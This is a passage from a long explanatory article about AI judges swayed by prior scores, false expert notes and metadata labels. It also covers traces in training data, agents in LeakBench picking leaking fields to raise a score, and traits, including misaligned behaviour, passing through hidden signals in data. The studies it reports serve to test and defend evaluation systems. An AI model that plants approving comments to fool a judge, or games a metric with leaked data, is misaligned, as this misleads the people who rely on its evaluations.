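| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell by a statistically significant amount for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though the fall for Llama 3.3 70B was too small to matter. The rises in the last column could be due to chance. In a real revision loop, a judge like Claude 4.5 Sonnet would send back many answers that it would otherwise have passed, and each would return with another failing score attached.

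There were only 20 answers, so the results are less precise than the number of scores makes them look. With a different selection of tasks, Claude's average fall could plausibly have been from 0.25 to 1.14. The effect was much weaker for code review (0.05 on average) than for the other kinds of task (0.28 to 0.34).

It isn't clear that the score itself caused the change. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with the first prompt, 4.80 with the second and 4.36 with the third, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summarisation task, a higher prior score did lead to a higher new one. Since the prior score always came with an attempt number, the experiment can't separate their effects.

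### Correcting another model's mistakes

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the communications company Infobip, also ran a test on 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had classified 219 of the cases correctly and 222 incorrectly, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge the cases again.

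Of the 222 errors, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 (21.6%) without the older model's label. With the label and the other metadata, it corrected only 25 (11.3%), a fall of 48%. This is the most realistic part of the study, because an earlier stage had really made these mistakes.

For the 219 correct cases, the researchers supplied a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with one. Of the 167 cases it had first judged correctly, it changed 17 (10%) to the wrong label supplied.

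### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summarisation answer, and neither reduced the total effect of the metadata. The metadata lowered the answer's average score by 0.43 with no remedy, by 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis of each criterion, and by 0.46 when the prompt warned that the metadata must not influence the judgment. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the new score, so a developer who checked only whether higher prior scores produced higher new ones would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

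The warning worked better on the compliance cases. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label. The warned model still corrected fewer of the 222 errors with the label (22.5%) than without it (29.7%), but the lower rate was about the same as the unwarned model's with no label. A warning may therefore help on some tasks, but developers would have to test it on their own tasks. Leaving out the earlier score is simpler if the judge doesn't need it.

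### Labels for source and date

Records also show who made something and when. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two responses and briefly explain their choice. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added invented labels, such as one dating a response to 2025 and another dating the other to 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again.

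They report two measures. The verdict shift rate is the difference in how often a judge picked the first response under the two arrangements. For example, in the study's forerunner, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found that GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times out of 100 when it had the newer date and 42 times when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. These are some of the 2026 results:

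| Labels | Judge | Material | Verdict shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Human or language model | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
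| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | −3 points | 46% |

Someone who checked these judges by reading their explanations would miss most of the influence of dates and sources. Nearly half of Qwen3-235B's explanations for factual answers mentioned the author's ethnicity, so a reader might also suspect it of racial bias, even though the ethnicity label barely changed its verdicts.

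Some of the preference for newer answers may be reasonable, since a factual answer from 1950 could be out of date, but that is harder to argue for stories. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which left little room to mention minor factors, but a label that shifts verdicts by 71 points is a major factor.

### Comments in code

Programmers' comments can contain claims about the code's author or quality. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested AI judges that read a program and decide whether it is correct. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs and added comments that didn't affect how the programs ran.

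A comment claiming that an expert had written the code misled some judges, but not by much. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 63.3% of incorrect Java programs without the comment and 59.0% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the effects were small and went in both directions. The comment "correct code", which is closer to an approval stamp, had a much larger effect. These are the results for Python:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Overall accuracy |
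|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 63% → 51% | 74% → 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 81% → 65% | 72% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 84% → 58% | 66% → 71% |

The comment was on every program, so it gave no information about which ones worked. Yet two of the three judges became more accurate overall, because they had been rejecting too many correct programs and the comment made them more lenient. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would see the improvement but miss that the judge was also accepting more faulty code.

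Having the judge write test cases first helped a little. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the comment then lowered accuracy on incorrect Python programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But writing tests first also lowered the judge's accuracy on programs without added comments, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Past verdicts can make a judge more lenient even when they concern other cases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied judge prompts that contain example verdicts. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. An equally large majority of rejections did not make the judge stricter than people.

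### Judges that can check the work

The judges described so far could only read, but a judge that can gather its own evidence might resist a false verdict better. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They first recorded each judge's verdict on about 980 cases. Then they added a sentence to the prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

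| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts that a false note overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% |

The most accurate judge was also the most easily misled. Sonnet 4.6 may look steadier than it is, because it produced the agent's work in two of the five datasets and may have favoured its own work.

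In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, both with and without the note. With the note, it still failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment" in its reasoning. A panel of models classified most of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts (67% and 75%) as cases where the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it. More tools or longer investigation would therefore not fix most of these errors.

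A note from someone who said they had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets, while the expert's note overturned 31%. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, claims about particular errors had the most influence when they came from a domain expert and the least when they came from an earlier AI judge. Notes that presented errors as possibilities for the judge to verify had, on average, less than half the effect of notes that presented them as facts. If a judge needs to know about earlier findings, it is probably better to present them as points to check.

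Brown and colleagues also tried a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict. With this instruction, false notes overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18% (averaged differently from the table above). But true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

### More accurate but less independent

The earlier verdicts in these experiments were much less reliable than most real ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their scores at random. Brown and colleagues' notes always contradicted the judge, so they were right only when the judge had been wrong, about a quarter of the time. A real reviewer's verdict usually contains useful information, so a judge that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

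Earlier scores can also help people judge consistently. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate when individual ratings were noisy. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a scored example from the same category to an AI judge's prompt to steady its scale. This is less of a threat to independence, because the example is a different case and doesn't reveal anyone's verdict on the one being scored.

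Seeing an earlier verdict on the same case can make a judge more accurate but less independent. Suppose a reviewer is right about 800 of 1,000 cases, makes mistakes independently of the judge, and records each verdict in a note that the judge reads. Suppose also that the judge behaves like Opus 4.7 in Brown and colleagues' experiment: it is right 76% of the time without a note, a false note overturns 38% of its correct verdicts, and a true note corrects 65% of its wrong ones. Finally, assume that a note that agrees with the judge changes nothing.

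| In 1,000 cases | Judge without the reviewer's verdict | Judge with the reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 763 | 827 |
| Reviewer's 200 mistakes that the judge catches | 153 | 94 |
| Reviewer's correct verdicts that the judge disputes | 190 | 67 |

If the judge's verdict is final, the company should show it the reviewer's verdict, because the judge makes fewer mistakes that way. If a person will check every case where the judge and the reviewer disagree, the company should withhold the reviewer's verdict from the judge. The person would then examine 343 cases instead of 161, but 47 of the reviewer's mistakes would go unnoticed instead of 106. The company could still use the reviewer's verdict after the judge has given its own.

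The compliance cases leave the same question open. When GPT-4.1 saw the older model's real labels, it corrected 23 fewer of the 222 errors than it did without labels. But the labels would probably have helped it on the other 219 cases, where the older model was right. Without labels, GPT-4.1 got 52 of those wrong. If correct labels had helped it get at least 23 of the 52 right, its overall accuracy would have been at least as high as without labels. The researchers supplied only wrong labels, so they didn't test this.

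### Judges of late 2026

Many of the judges in these studies are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and even Claude Opus 4.7 is no longer among the newest models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a new judge can differ from the one it replaces in its strictness, its ranking of answers and how finely it distinguishes between them, and that being newer doesn't predict whether it will be stricter or more lenient.

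The best evidence on recent models comes from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They reran most of the tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of twelve biases in AI judges. The judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had to choose the better of two answers. Some prompts included a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Others attributed the worse answer to a well-known model and the better one to an older, weaker model. The researchers counted a bias only if the evidence showed that a cue changed more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. By that standard, neither cue biased any of the five judges from 2026.

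In one example, Sonnet 5.5's explanation mentioned the claimed majority and gave a reason for disregarding it, unlike the older judges that followed labels without mentioning them. Invented citations still led the newer judges to rate good answers less favorably, though it may be reasonable to distrust an answer with a dubious source.

This is encouraging, but the study didn't test whether the newest judges can ignore prior scores, approvals or an expert's review of the same case. Its prompt also included an instruction not to favour particular names.

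Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The claimed majority biased five of them. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond the rate expected by chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The ordinary judges from 2026 typically cost 37 times as much to run as the decision models, so a company that switches to a decision model to save money could reintroduce a bias that was mostly absent from its previous judge.

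## Finding traces in a dataset

Researchers found many of the traces in the earlier sections, such as the chest drains in X-rays, largely by luck. An office that plans to train a model on its files, or to give a model those files to work on, can search more systematically:

1. Ask the people who handle the files to describe every step, from a file's arrival to its export for training.
2. List the mark that each step leaves, including any blank.
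3. Record when each mark or database field came into existence, and who or what created it.
4. Search the files for repeated phrases, marks and gaps that are missing from the list.
5. Rank everything by how strongly it predicts the label.
6. Fit a trace-only baseline to measure how much of the label the traces reveal together.

No study seems to have tested the whole sequence, but there is evidence about several of the steps. The interviews come first because a ranking can't distinguish a trace from legitimate evidence. In a set of government documents, "confidential informant" may predict an exemption because informants need protection, while "withheld in part" may predict it because an official typed the phrase after deciding. Both phrases would rank high, and an auditor has to know who wrote each one to tell which is the trace.

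### Mapping the workflow

Manuals often leave out staff habits. The benefit office's manual might require reviewers to stamp every file, but any clerk could tell an auditor that reviewers rarely do when they expect a refusal. The auditor should also ask what has changed, because a form introduced in 2016 can mean something different from the one it replaced.

The result is an inventory. This one is for the invented benefit office:

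| Step | Mark | Exists before the decision? | Depends on someone's judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk logs the claim | Date of receipt | Yes | No |
| Reviewer reads the file | Stamp, pencil notes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer considers asking for a medical report | Request form, or no form | Yes | Yes |
| Software writes the letter | Appeal paragraph | No | Yes |
| Contractor scans the file | Batch number | No | Yes, if the office boxes refusals separately |
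| Language model summarises the file | Stock phrases | No | Possibly |

The batch number is easy to overlook because the contractor has no part in deciding the claim. But if the office sends its refusals in separate boxes, the number reveals the outcome. The last row is included because processing can add traces that were not in the original files, such as the facts a language model invented for consent-remand forms.

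### LeakBench and the time of each field

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, turned the question of when a field came into existence into a rule that software can apply. They built a set of checks for AI agents that develop medical prediction models, but the rule would work for any table of records. Each task has a prediction time, and each field has an availability of 1 if its value existed by then and 0 if it didn't:

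A(field) = 1 if t(field) ≤ t(prediction), otherwise 0

A field that someone calculates from other fields is available only if all of its sources are, so it inherits the lowest value among them:

A(derived field) = minimum of A(source) over all its sources

For example, a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital may use the patient's age but not the length of stay, which nobody knows yet. A "risk score" calculated from both has an availability of 0. If a calculated field has no documented sources, the software treats it as unavailable.

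The same field can be available for one task and not for another. In two of the study's three datasets, the prediction time was admission. In MIMIC-IV, which covers 430,731 admissions, it was 24 hours after admission, so models could use the first day's laboratory results. Values in the same column may also differ in availability. A hospital's summary of a stay lists the illnesses a patient arrived with alongside complications that developed later. The Chinese hospital records in the study had a separate flag for diagnoses present on admission, and without it nobody could have applied the rule to those records.

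#### Why filtering by name fails

A simpler safeguard is a list of forbidden field names, such as "length_of_stay". Bao and colleagues tested such a list on synthetic patient data with three leaking fields. A basic program built a model by repeatedly adding whichever field most improved the model's score. The researchers then changed only the fields' names and ran the program again.

| Names of the leaking fields | Program chose them | Name filter caught them | Availability rule caught them |
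|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Opaque, such as "f_01" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Misleading, such as "severity_index" for length of stay | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The name filter also missed a leaking field that the researchers had combined into a new one called "composite_risk". The availability rule caught the new field whether or not it had documented sources. Old office databases are full of abbreviations that only a few employees understand, so a name filter would probably do badly there even if nobody had disguised the fields.

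#### What current agents chose

In September 2026 the researchers gave the synthetic data to agents based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra, which explored it with code and chose the fields for a model. When the instructions asked only for the highest AUROC, both agents chose leaking fields in 10 of 10 runs. When the instructions added that the model had to predict at admission and use no later data, neither agent chose leaking fields in any of its 10 runs. With so few runs, each agent's true rate under the second instructions could still be as high as 31%.

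The agents in the first case weren't disobeying anyone, since nobody had told them the prediction time. The basic program also used the leaking fields, without any language model, so the pressure to use them comes from the score. This is a good reason to state the prediction time in the task. However, Claude Fable 5.1, which the researchers ran through a chat interface, confirmed that the fields raised the score and still left them out in all six runs, three with the instruction and three without.

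A month earlier, agents using older models chose leaking fields more often despite being told the prediction time. DeepSeek V3 did so in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. The full logs of those runs are unavailable, and the software around the models also changed, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

AUROC, the usual score, would not have exposed these choices. In MIMIC-IV, the leaking fields raised it by only 0.07, but they raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when deaths are rare, by 0.38. Once the software had information on each field's availability, dropping the unavailable fields and retraining removed the leak in all ten runs of the synthetic test, without a language model.

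#### Limits of the rule

Bao and colleagues call LeakBench a testbed rather than a validated benchmark, mainly because no independent clinical experts have checked its rules or availability values. The September runs used only synthetic patients. In an earlier September batch, DeepSeek's output was unusable in 9 of 20 runs, so the researchers allowed more steps and made the later batch their main result. The usable runs in the earlier batch showed the same pattern (3 of 3 without the instruction and 0 of 8 with it).

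They also list six kinds of error that the rule doesn't catch:

- false statements about where a field came from, which the software trusts
- leaks in the code that prepares the data, such as rescaling values with an average that includes the test patients
- mistakes in how or when the outcome was defined
- confounding among fields that were available in time
- unfairness to subgroups, or predicted risks that become inaccurate for them
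- changes after people start using the model

Like other leakage checks, the rule concerns only time, so it also allows a reviewer's stamp that is already on the file. An auditor could add a second value to each field to show whether it depends on someone's judgment. In a similar way to the first value, a calculated field would be marked as depending on judgment if any of its sources does. A "file completeness score" that counts stamps would then carry the same warning as the stamps.

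### Ranking phrases, marks and gaps

Suppose an agency has 10,000 documents and 2,000 of them (20%) have the label "exempt". A search for repeated wording finds a phrase in 300 documents, 270 of them exempt. The lift compares the share of exempt documents among those with the phrase to the share overall:

lift = 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

Pointwise mutual information expresses the same ratio in bits:

log₂(4.5) ≈ 2.2 bits

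Each bit doubles the probability, so the phrase makes an exemption a little more than four times as likely. This strong association barely changes overall accuracy. A program that always answers "not exempt" is right about 8,000 documents, or 80%. If it instead answers "exempt" whenever the phrase appears, it gains 270 correct answers and loses 30, which raises its accuracy to 82.4%. Its AUROC is only 0.57. In the 300 documents that contain the phrase, however, accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, and a model could reach that level without using anything else in them.

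The effects of several such phrases can add up. If five equally predictive phrases each appear in a separate set of 300 documents, a program that looks only for them is right 92% of the time and finds 1,350 of the 2,000 exempt documents. Each phrase alone adds only 2.4 points to accuracy, which can hide the size of the combined effect, so the last step is to fit one baseline to all the suspected traces together.

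Lift and pointwise mutual information both tend to rank rare phrases highly. A phrase that appears in only two documents, both exempt, has a lift of 5, which puts it above the phrase in the example. But any two unrelated documents have a 4% chance of both being exempt, so among 50,000 such phrases about 2,000 would reach that score by luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the phrase in 300 documents, because chance would put about 60 of them among the exempt, give or take 7. An auditor can set a minimum count, and should fit the baseline on one part of the data and test it on another. The auditor should also check for copies, since 300 copies of one memo are closer to one observation than to 300.

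Ranking all the files together can also miss a trace. If one regional office stamps its approvals and another stamps its refusals, the stamp may have a lift of 1 overall, but a model that can identify each file's office may still predict nearly every outcome from the stamp. The auditor should repeat the ranking for each office and period.

Missing values belong in the same ranking, represented by a yes-or-no field that records whether each value is blank. For scanned pages, a detector for stamps or handwriting can provide the equivalent field, but its errors will make the association look weaker than it is.

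If a baseline that uses only the traces reaches 92% accuracy and the full model reaches 93%, the model may have learned little else, though only a test of the model itself can show whether it has. If the baseline's accuracy is low, that is evidence only about the traces someone thought to include.

### Letting an agent search

The slowest part of the search is looking for things nobody has listed. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave this job to a language model agent. It searched the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages for training language models. The agent could count, sample and search, but open at most 300 documents per run. Its instructions didn't mention any particular defect. For each problem it found, it wrote a rule to select the affected documents, and a native speaker then labelled samples without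 knowing which rule had picked them.

Three runs, at under $3 each, produced seven different rules. The largest selected 1.4 million machine-generated pages (5.32% of the corpus) that had passed the developers' filters. For six of the rules, the speaker found defects in 53% to 100% of the sampled documents, compared with 8% in a random sample. The human check was necessary because the rate for the seventh rule was only 7%.

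The researchers also gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a fixed criterion, such as an uncertain language label. The best criterion yielded more confirmed rules than any of the agent's runs, at less than half the cost. However, the agent also measured how common each problem was and explained why the filters had missed it.

These defects were spam and text in the wrong language, not marks of anyone's decision. But the rules are also useful for office files because an office can rerun them, and running all seven on the whole corpus took 0.7 seconds. The benefit office could keep a similar rule that searches each new export for the appeal paragraph and stops the training if it finds one.

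### Searching a language model's training text

Counting phrases in 10,000 documents is easy, but a language model's training corpus can have trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Infini-gram, a search engine built for corpora of this size, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text from that position to the end. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so the software can find and count them without reading the whole corpus.

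*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used infini-gram to connect the answers of Olmo models to their training text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the full training data for these models. For one of them, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of an answer that also appear word for word in that data, keeps the ones with the least common wording, and shows up to ten documents that contain each one. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

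Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The document may not even concern the same subject. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked an Olmo model about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can develop from helping trauma victims. OLMoTrace matched the answer's list of symptoms to documents about perfectionism and about nicotine and caffeine. In November 2025, Olmo 3 gave a wrong account of the programmer Simon Willison's career, and none of the documents that OLMoTrace highlighted looked relevant to Willison.

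Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variable names had been changed. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

Two newer tools match text less strictly. InfiniSearch has a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, and searches for documents that contain suitable combinations of them. In the trauma example, its own ranking placed no document from OLMoTrace above 46th. This is a single case, and irrelevant documents still appeared among the top 20 for most claims. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) finds phrases similar to the query in meaning and word order, again in corpora of trillions of tokens.

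Exact matching is less of a drawback for an auditor looking for template text, since a template repeats the same words. But the parts that people fill in can prevent matches. A search for "Dear Mr Hartman, we have refused your claim" might find one letter, while "we have refused your claim" finds them all. Approximate matching helps when clerks have retyped the template text from memory or a scanner has misread it.

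Access is a bigger obstacle. According to Ruckdeschel and colleagues, infini-gram's public service is the only searchable index of a corpus this large that outsiders can use. Most leading models have no public training data to search.

#### Estimating which documents mattered

Data attribution tries to measure a document's effect on a model instead of its resemblance to the answer. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates how an answer would change if the model had trained without a given document. For a training document z and an answer q, the estimate is

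influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. Each gradient ∇L gives the change in parameters that would raise the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers use approximations. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for several of them.

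Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the method finds the right documents. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, or about a certain fact, from a training corpus. They trained small models with and without those sentences to confirm that the models learned the construction or fact from them, then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. A sentence can score highly because it shares some other feature with the question.

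Total influence scores for whole kinds of documents may be more useful to an auditor than scores for single documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who added up influence estimates to see which kinds of text had shaped a model's answers about people's beliefs and emotions. Someone who suspected that the old "NOTICE 7" letters had influenced a model could add up their scores in the same way. A high total would be a reason to retrain the model without them.

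### What the documentation should record

Developers document their work in several standard forms. Datasheets and dataset nutrition labels describe a dataset's contents and how people collected it, model cards describe a model's intended uses and limitations, and AI bills of materials list the outside components of a system. These mostly describe a dataset or model as a whole, not the individual marks in the data.

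Archivists use the word "paradata" for information about the procedures and tools that people used to create or process a record, and about the people who carried them out. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) adopts this definition from InterPARES. The term comes from survey research in the late 1990s, where it referred to by-products such as a respondent's keystrokes. Researchers have since applied it to comments that interviewers wrote in the margins of questionnaires. A margin note on a case file could count as paradata too, so an engineer who removes such notes from a model's input should keep them in a separate file.

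Some specialists think the word is unnecessary jargon for something that metadata and provenance already cover, though one of these critics also wants the process documented. Cost is a more practical objection, since somebody has to write the entries and keep them accurate. The cost is lower if people document only the marks in the inventory. An entry for the appeal paragraph might look like this:

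| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What creates it? | Letter software, when a clerk selects a refusal code |
| When? | After the decision |
| Has the practice changed? | Clerks typed it by hand before 2016 and sometimes forgot |
| What happened to it later? | A contractor scanned the letters in 2021, and the software misread some headings |
| Did anyone remove it before training? | Yes, but the archive keeps the full pages |
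| How do we know? | Interview with the supervisor of the letters team |

The entries need to accompany the data. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, point out that people usually lose track of where data came from once it moves to another organisation or system. They propose recording the whole chain, including the inputs to each decision and its later effects. For the benefit files, a company that buys the scans would also receive the note about refusals.

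Models now make many of the intermediate decisions as well. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the published ancestry of 15 families of AI models and found 2,778 dependencies on other models, datasets and websites, some of them nine steps removed. The 13 types of dependency include one model labelling or filtering another's training data. The paper reports that an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and then repeated them. An entry for a label should therefore name the model that produced it, along with that model's version and base model.

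### Signals that reading cannot find

The base model matters because a labelling model can pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in April 2026, reports the same effect for a teacher with broadly misaligned behaviour. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

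Useful abilities can pass between models in a similar way. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write better code. They then collected everyday prompts on which the original model was almost evenly split between two ordinary words. On one prompt, the original slightly preferred "tie", while the trained copy chose "jacket". They call such changes the behavioural shadow of the training. They then trained a fresh copy of the original on 5,664 of these one-word answers, none of which involved code.

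This student solved 51.2% of the problems in a programming test. A control student solved 45.9% after training on the same prompts and words, but with the words assigned to different prompts. Counting words would reveal no difference between the two datasets, and a person reading them would see only harmless choices about things like clothes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five new sets of prompts and five new teachers, the average gain was 4.8 points.

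Researchers disagree about how robust such transfer is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the version with animals and numbers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none, compared with 8.9% before training.

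Zhang and colleagues did find a gain of 4.7 points when they trained the whole model. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues chose prompts where a slight change in the teacher would alter its answer, and they measured an ability instead of a stated preference. But it's still unclear how much would pass through data that nobody had chosen for the purpose.

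Labels on case files fall into that category. Suppose an agency has a language model label 10,000 documents "exempt" or "not exempt", then trains a second model from the same base on the labelled documents. Each label is a choice between two answers, like "tie" or "jacket". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on transfer through binary preference labels. Most documents are probably easy to classify, so their labels would reveal less about the labelling model than the specially chosen prompts did. No study seems to have tested this on office records.

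An auditor can't rule out transfer by reading the documents and labels, however carefully. The documentation offers some protection because it shows whether the two models share a base, and transfer seems to depend largely on that. If they do, the agency can have a model from another family produce the labels. That model's ordinary biases could still affect the labels, but comparing the labels with human decisions might reveal this.

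## Testing whether a model depends on a trace

A high score for a trace-only baseline doesn't show that a particular model depends on the traces, because a model that receives the whole file may have learned to use the rest of it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) demonstrated this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using the language test in which workers' habits gave away many of the answers. A model given only the workers' sentences was right 70% of the time, and one also given the picture descriptions was right 91% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger then edited 300 descriptions to change the right answer without changing the worker's sentence. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false if the description puts the girl in a green field, but true if it puts her on an ox in the Sahara.

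A model that relied on the sentence alone would mostly have repeated its old answer. The full model gave the new answer 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth, so it was using the descriptions, though not reliably. Srikanth and Rudinger call a high baseline score a warning sign that the full model might be ignoring the rest of the input.

A low baseline score doesn't rule out traces in the data either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns that appear only when a model has both parts of the input. In the same test, a sentence about a crying child tended to be false if the description ended with the word "camera", presumably because children smile for photographs. The baseline couldn't detect this pattern because it wasn't given the description.

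### Partial inputs

The easiest way to test a finished model is to give it only part of each record. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images from six datasets: AMBOSS, the JAMA Clinical Challenge, the health and medicine part of MMMU, MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the NEJM Image Challenge. People often take a high score on such questions as evidence that a model can interpret the images. The table shows the average for 13 configurations of open models.

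| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% |
| Question and answer options | 53.96% |
| Image and answer options | 43.84% |
| Answer options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would be right about 22% of the time. The models kept most of their accuracy without the image, but not all of this is due to shortcuts, since the question often describes the patient's history, which a doctor would also use. Success with the options alone is more suspicious. The researchers also trained a small model to pick the answer from the options, using details such as their length and the name of the dataset. On MedThinkVQA it was right 57.78% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

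These results show which routes to an answer are open. A model might still use the image whenever it has one, so Wang and colleagues treat success on partial inputs as only the second of four levels of evidence:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Suspected cue | A rule or a model flags something that might give the answer away |
| Supported by partial inputs | Models can still answer without the image or the question |
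| Supported by a repair | Models behave differently after an edit removes or neutralises the cue |
| Validated by experts | Medical experts judge that the edit weakened the cue and left the question valid |

The last level makes it less likely that the model changed its answer only because the edit spoiled the question, but it adds no evidence about the model.

### Removing the trace

In many of the questions, the correct option was the longest. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options without changing their meaning and left the correct option unchanged. They made similar repairs for two other cues. Seventeen model configurations then answered each original and each repaired question 20 times.

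| Cue | Matched pairs | Change in accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct option has wording about a place, source, procedure or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options stand out because of words like "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

The length repair cost the small model Qwen3.5-2B 10.72 points. It cost GPT-5.4 only 1.78, which could be chance.

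Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the other wrong options 2.87 points less often. If accuracy had fallen only because the repaired questions were harder, models should have chosen all the wrong options more often. When the researchers instead shortened the correct option and showed models only the options, models chose it 6.79 points less often. The difference was close to zero for 21 questions whose text this process left unchanged. Length is therefore probably the main explanation, although the new wording may also have made some wrong options more plausible.

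#### Arrows and other marks on images

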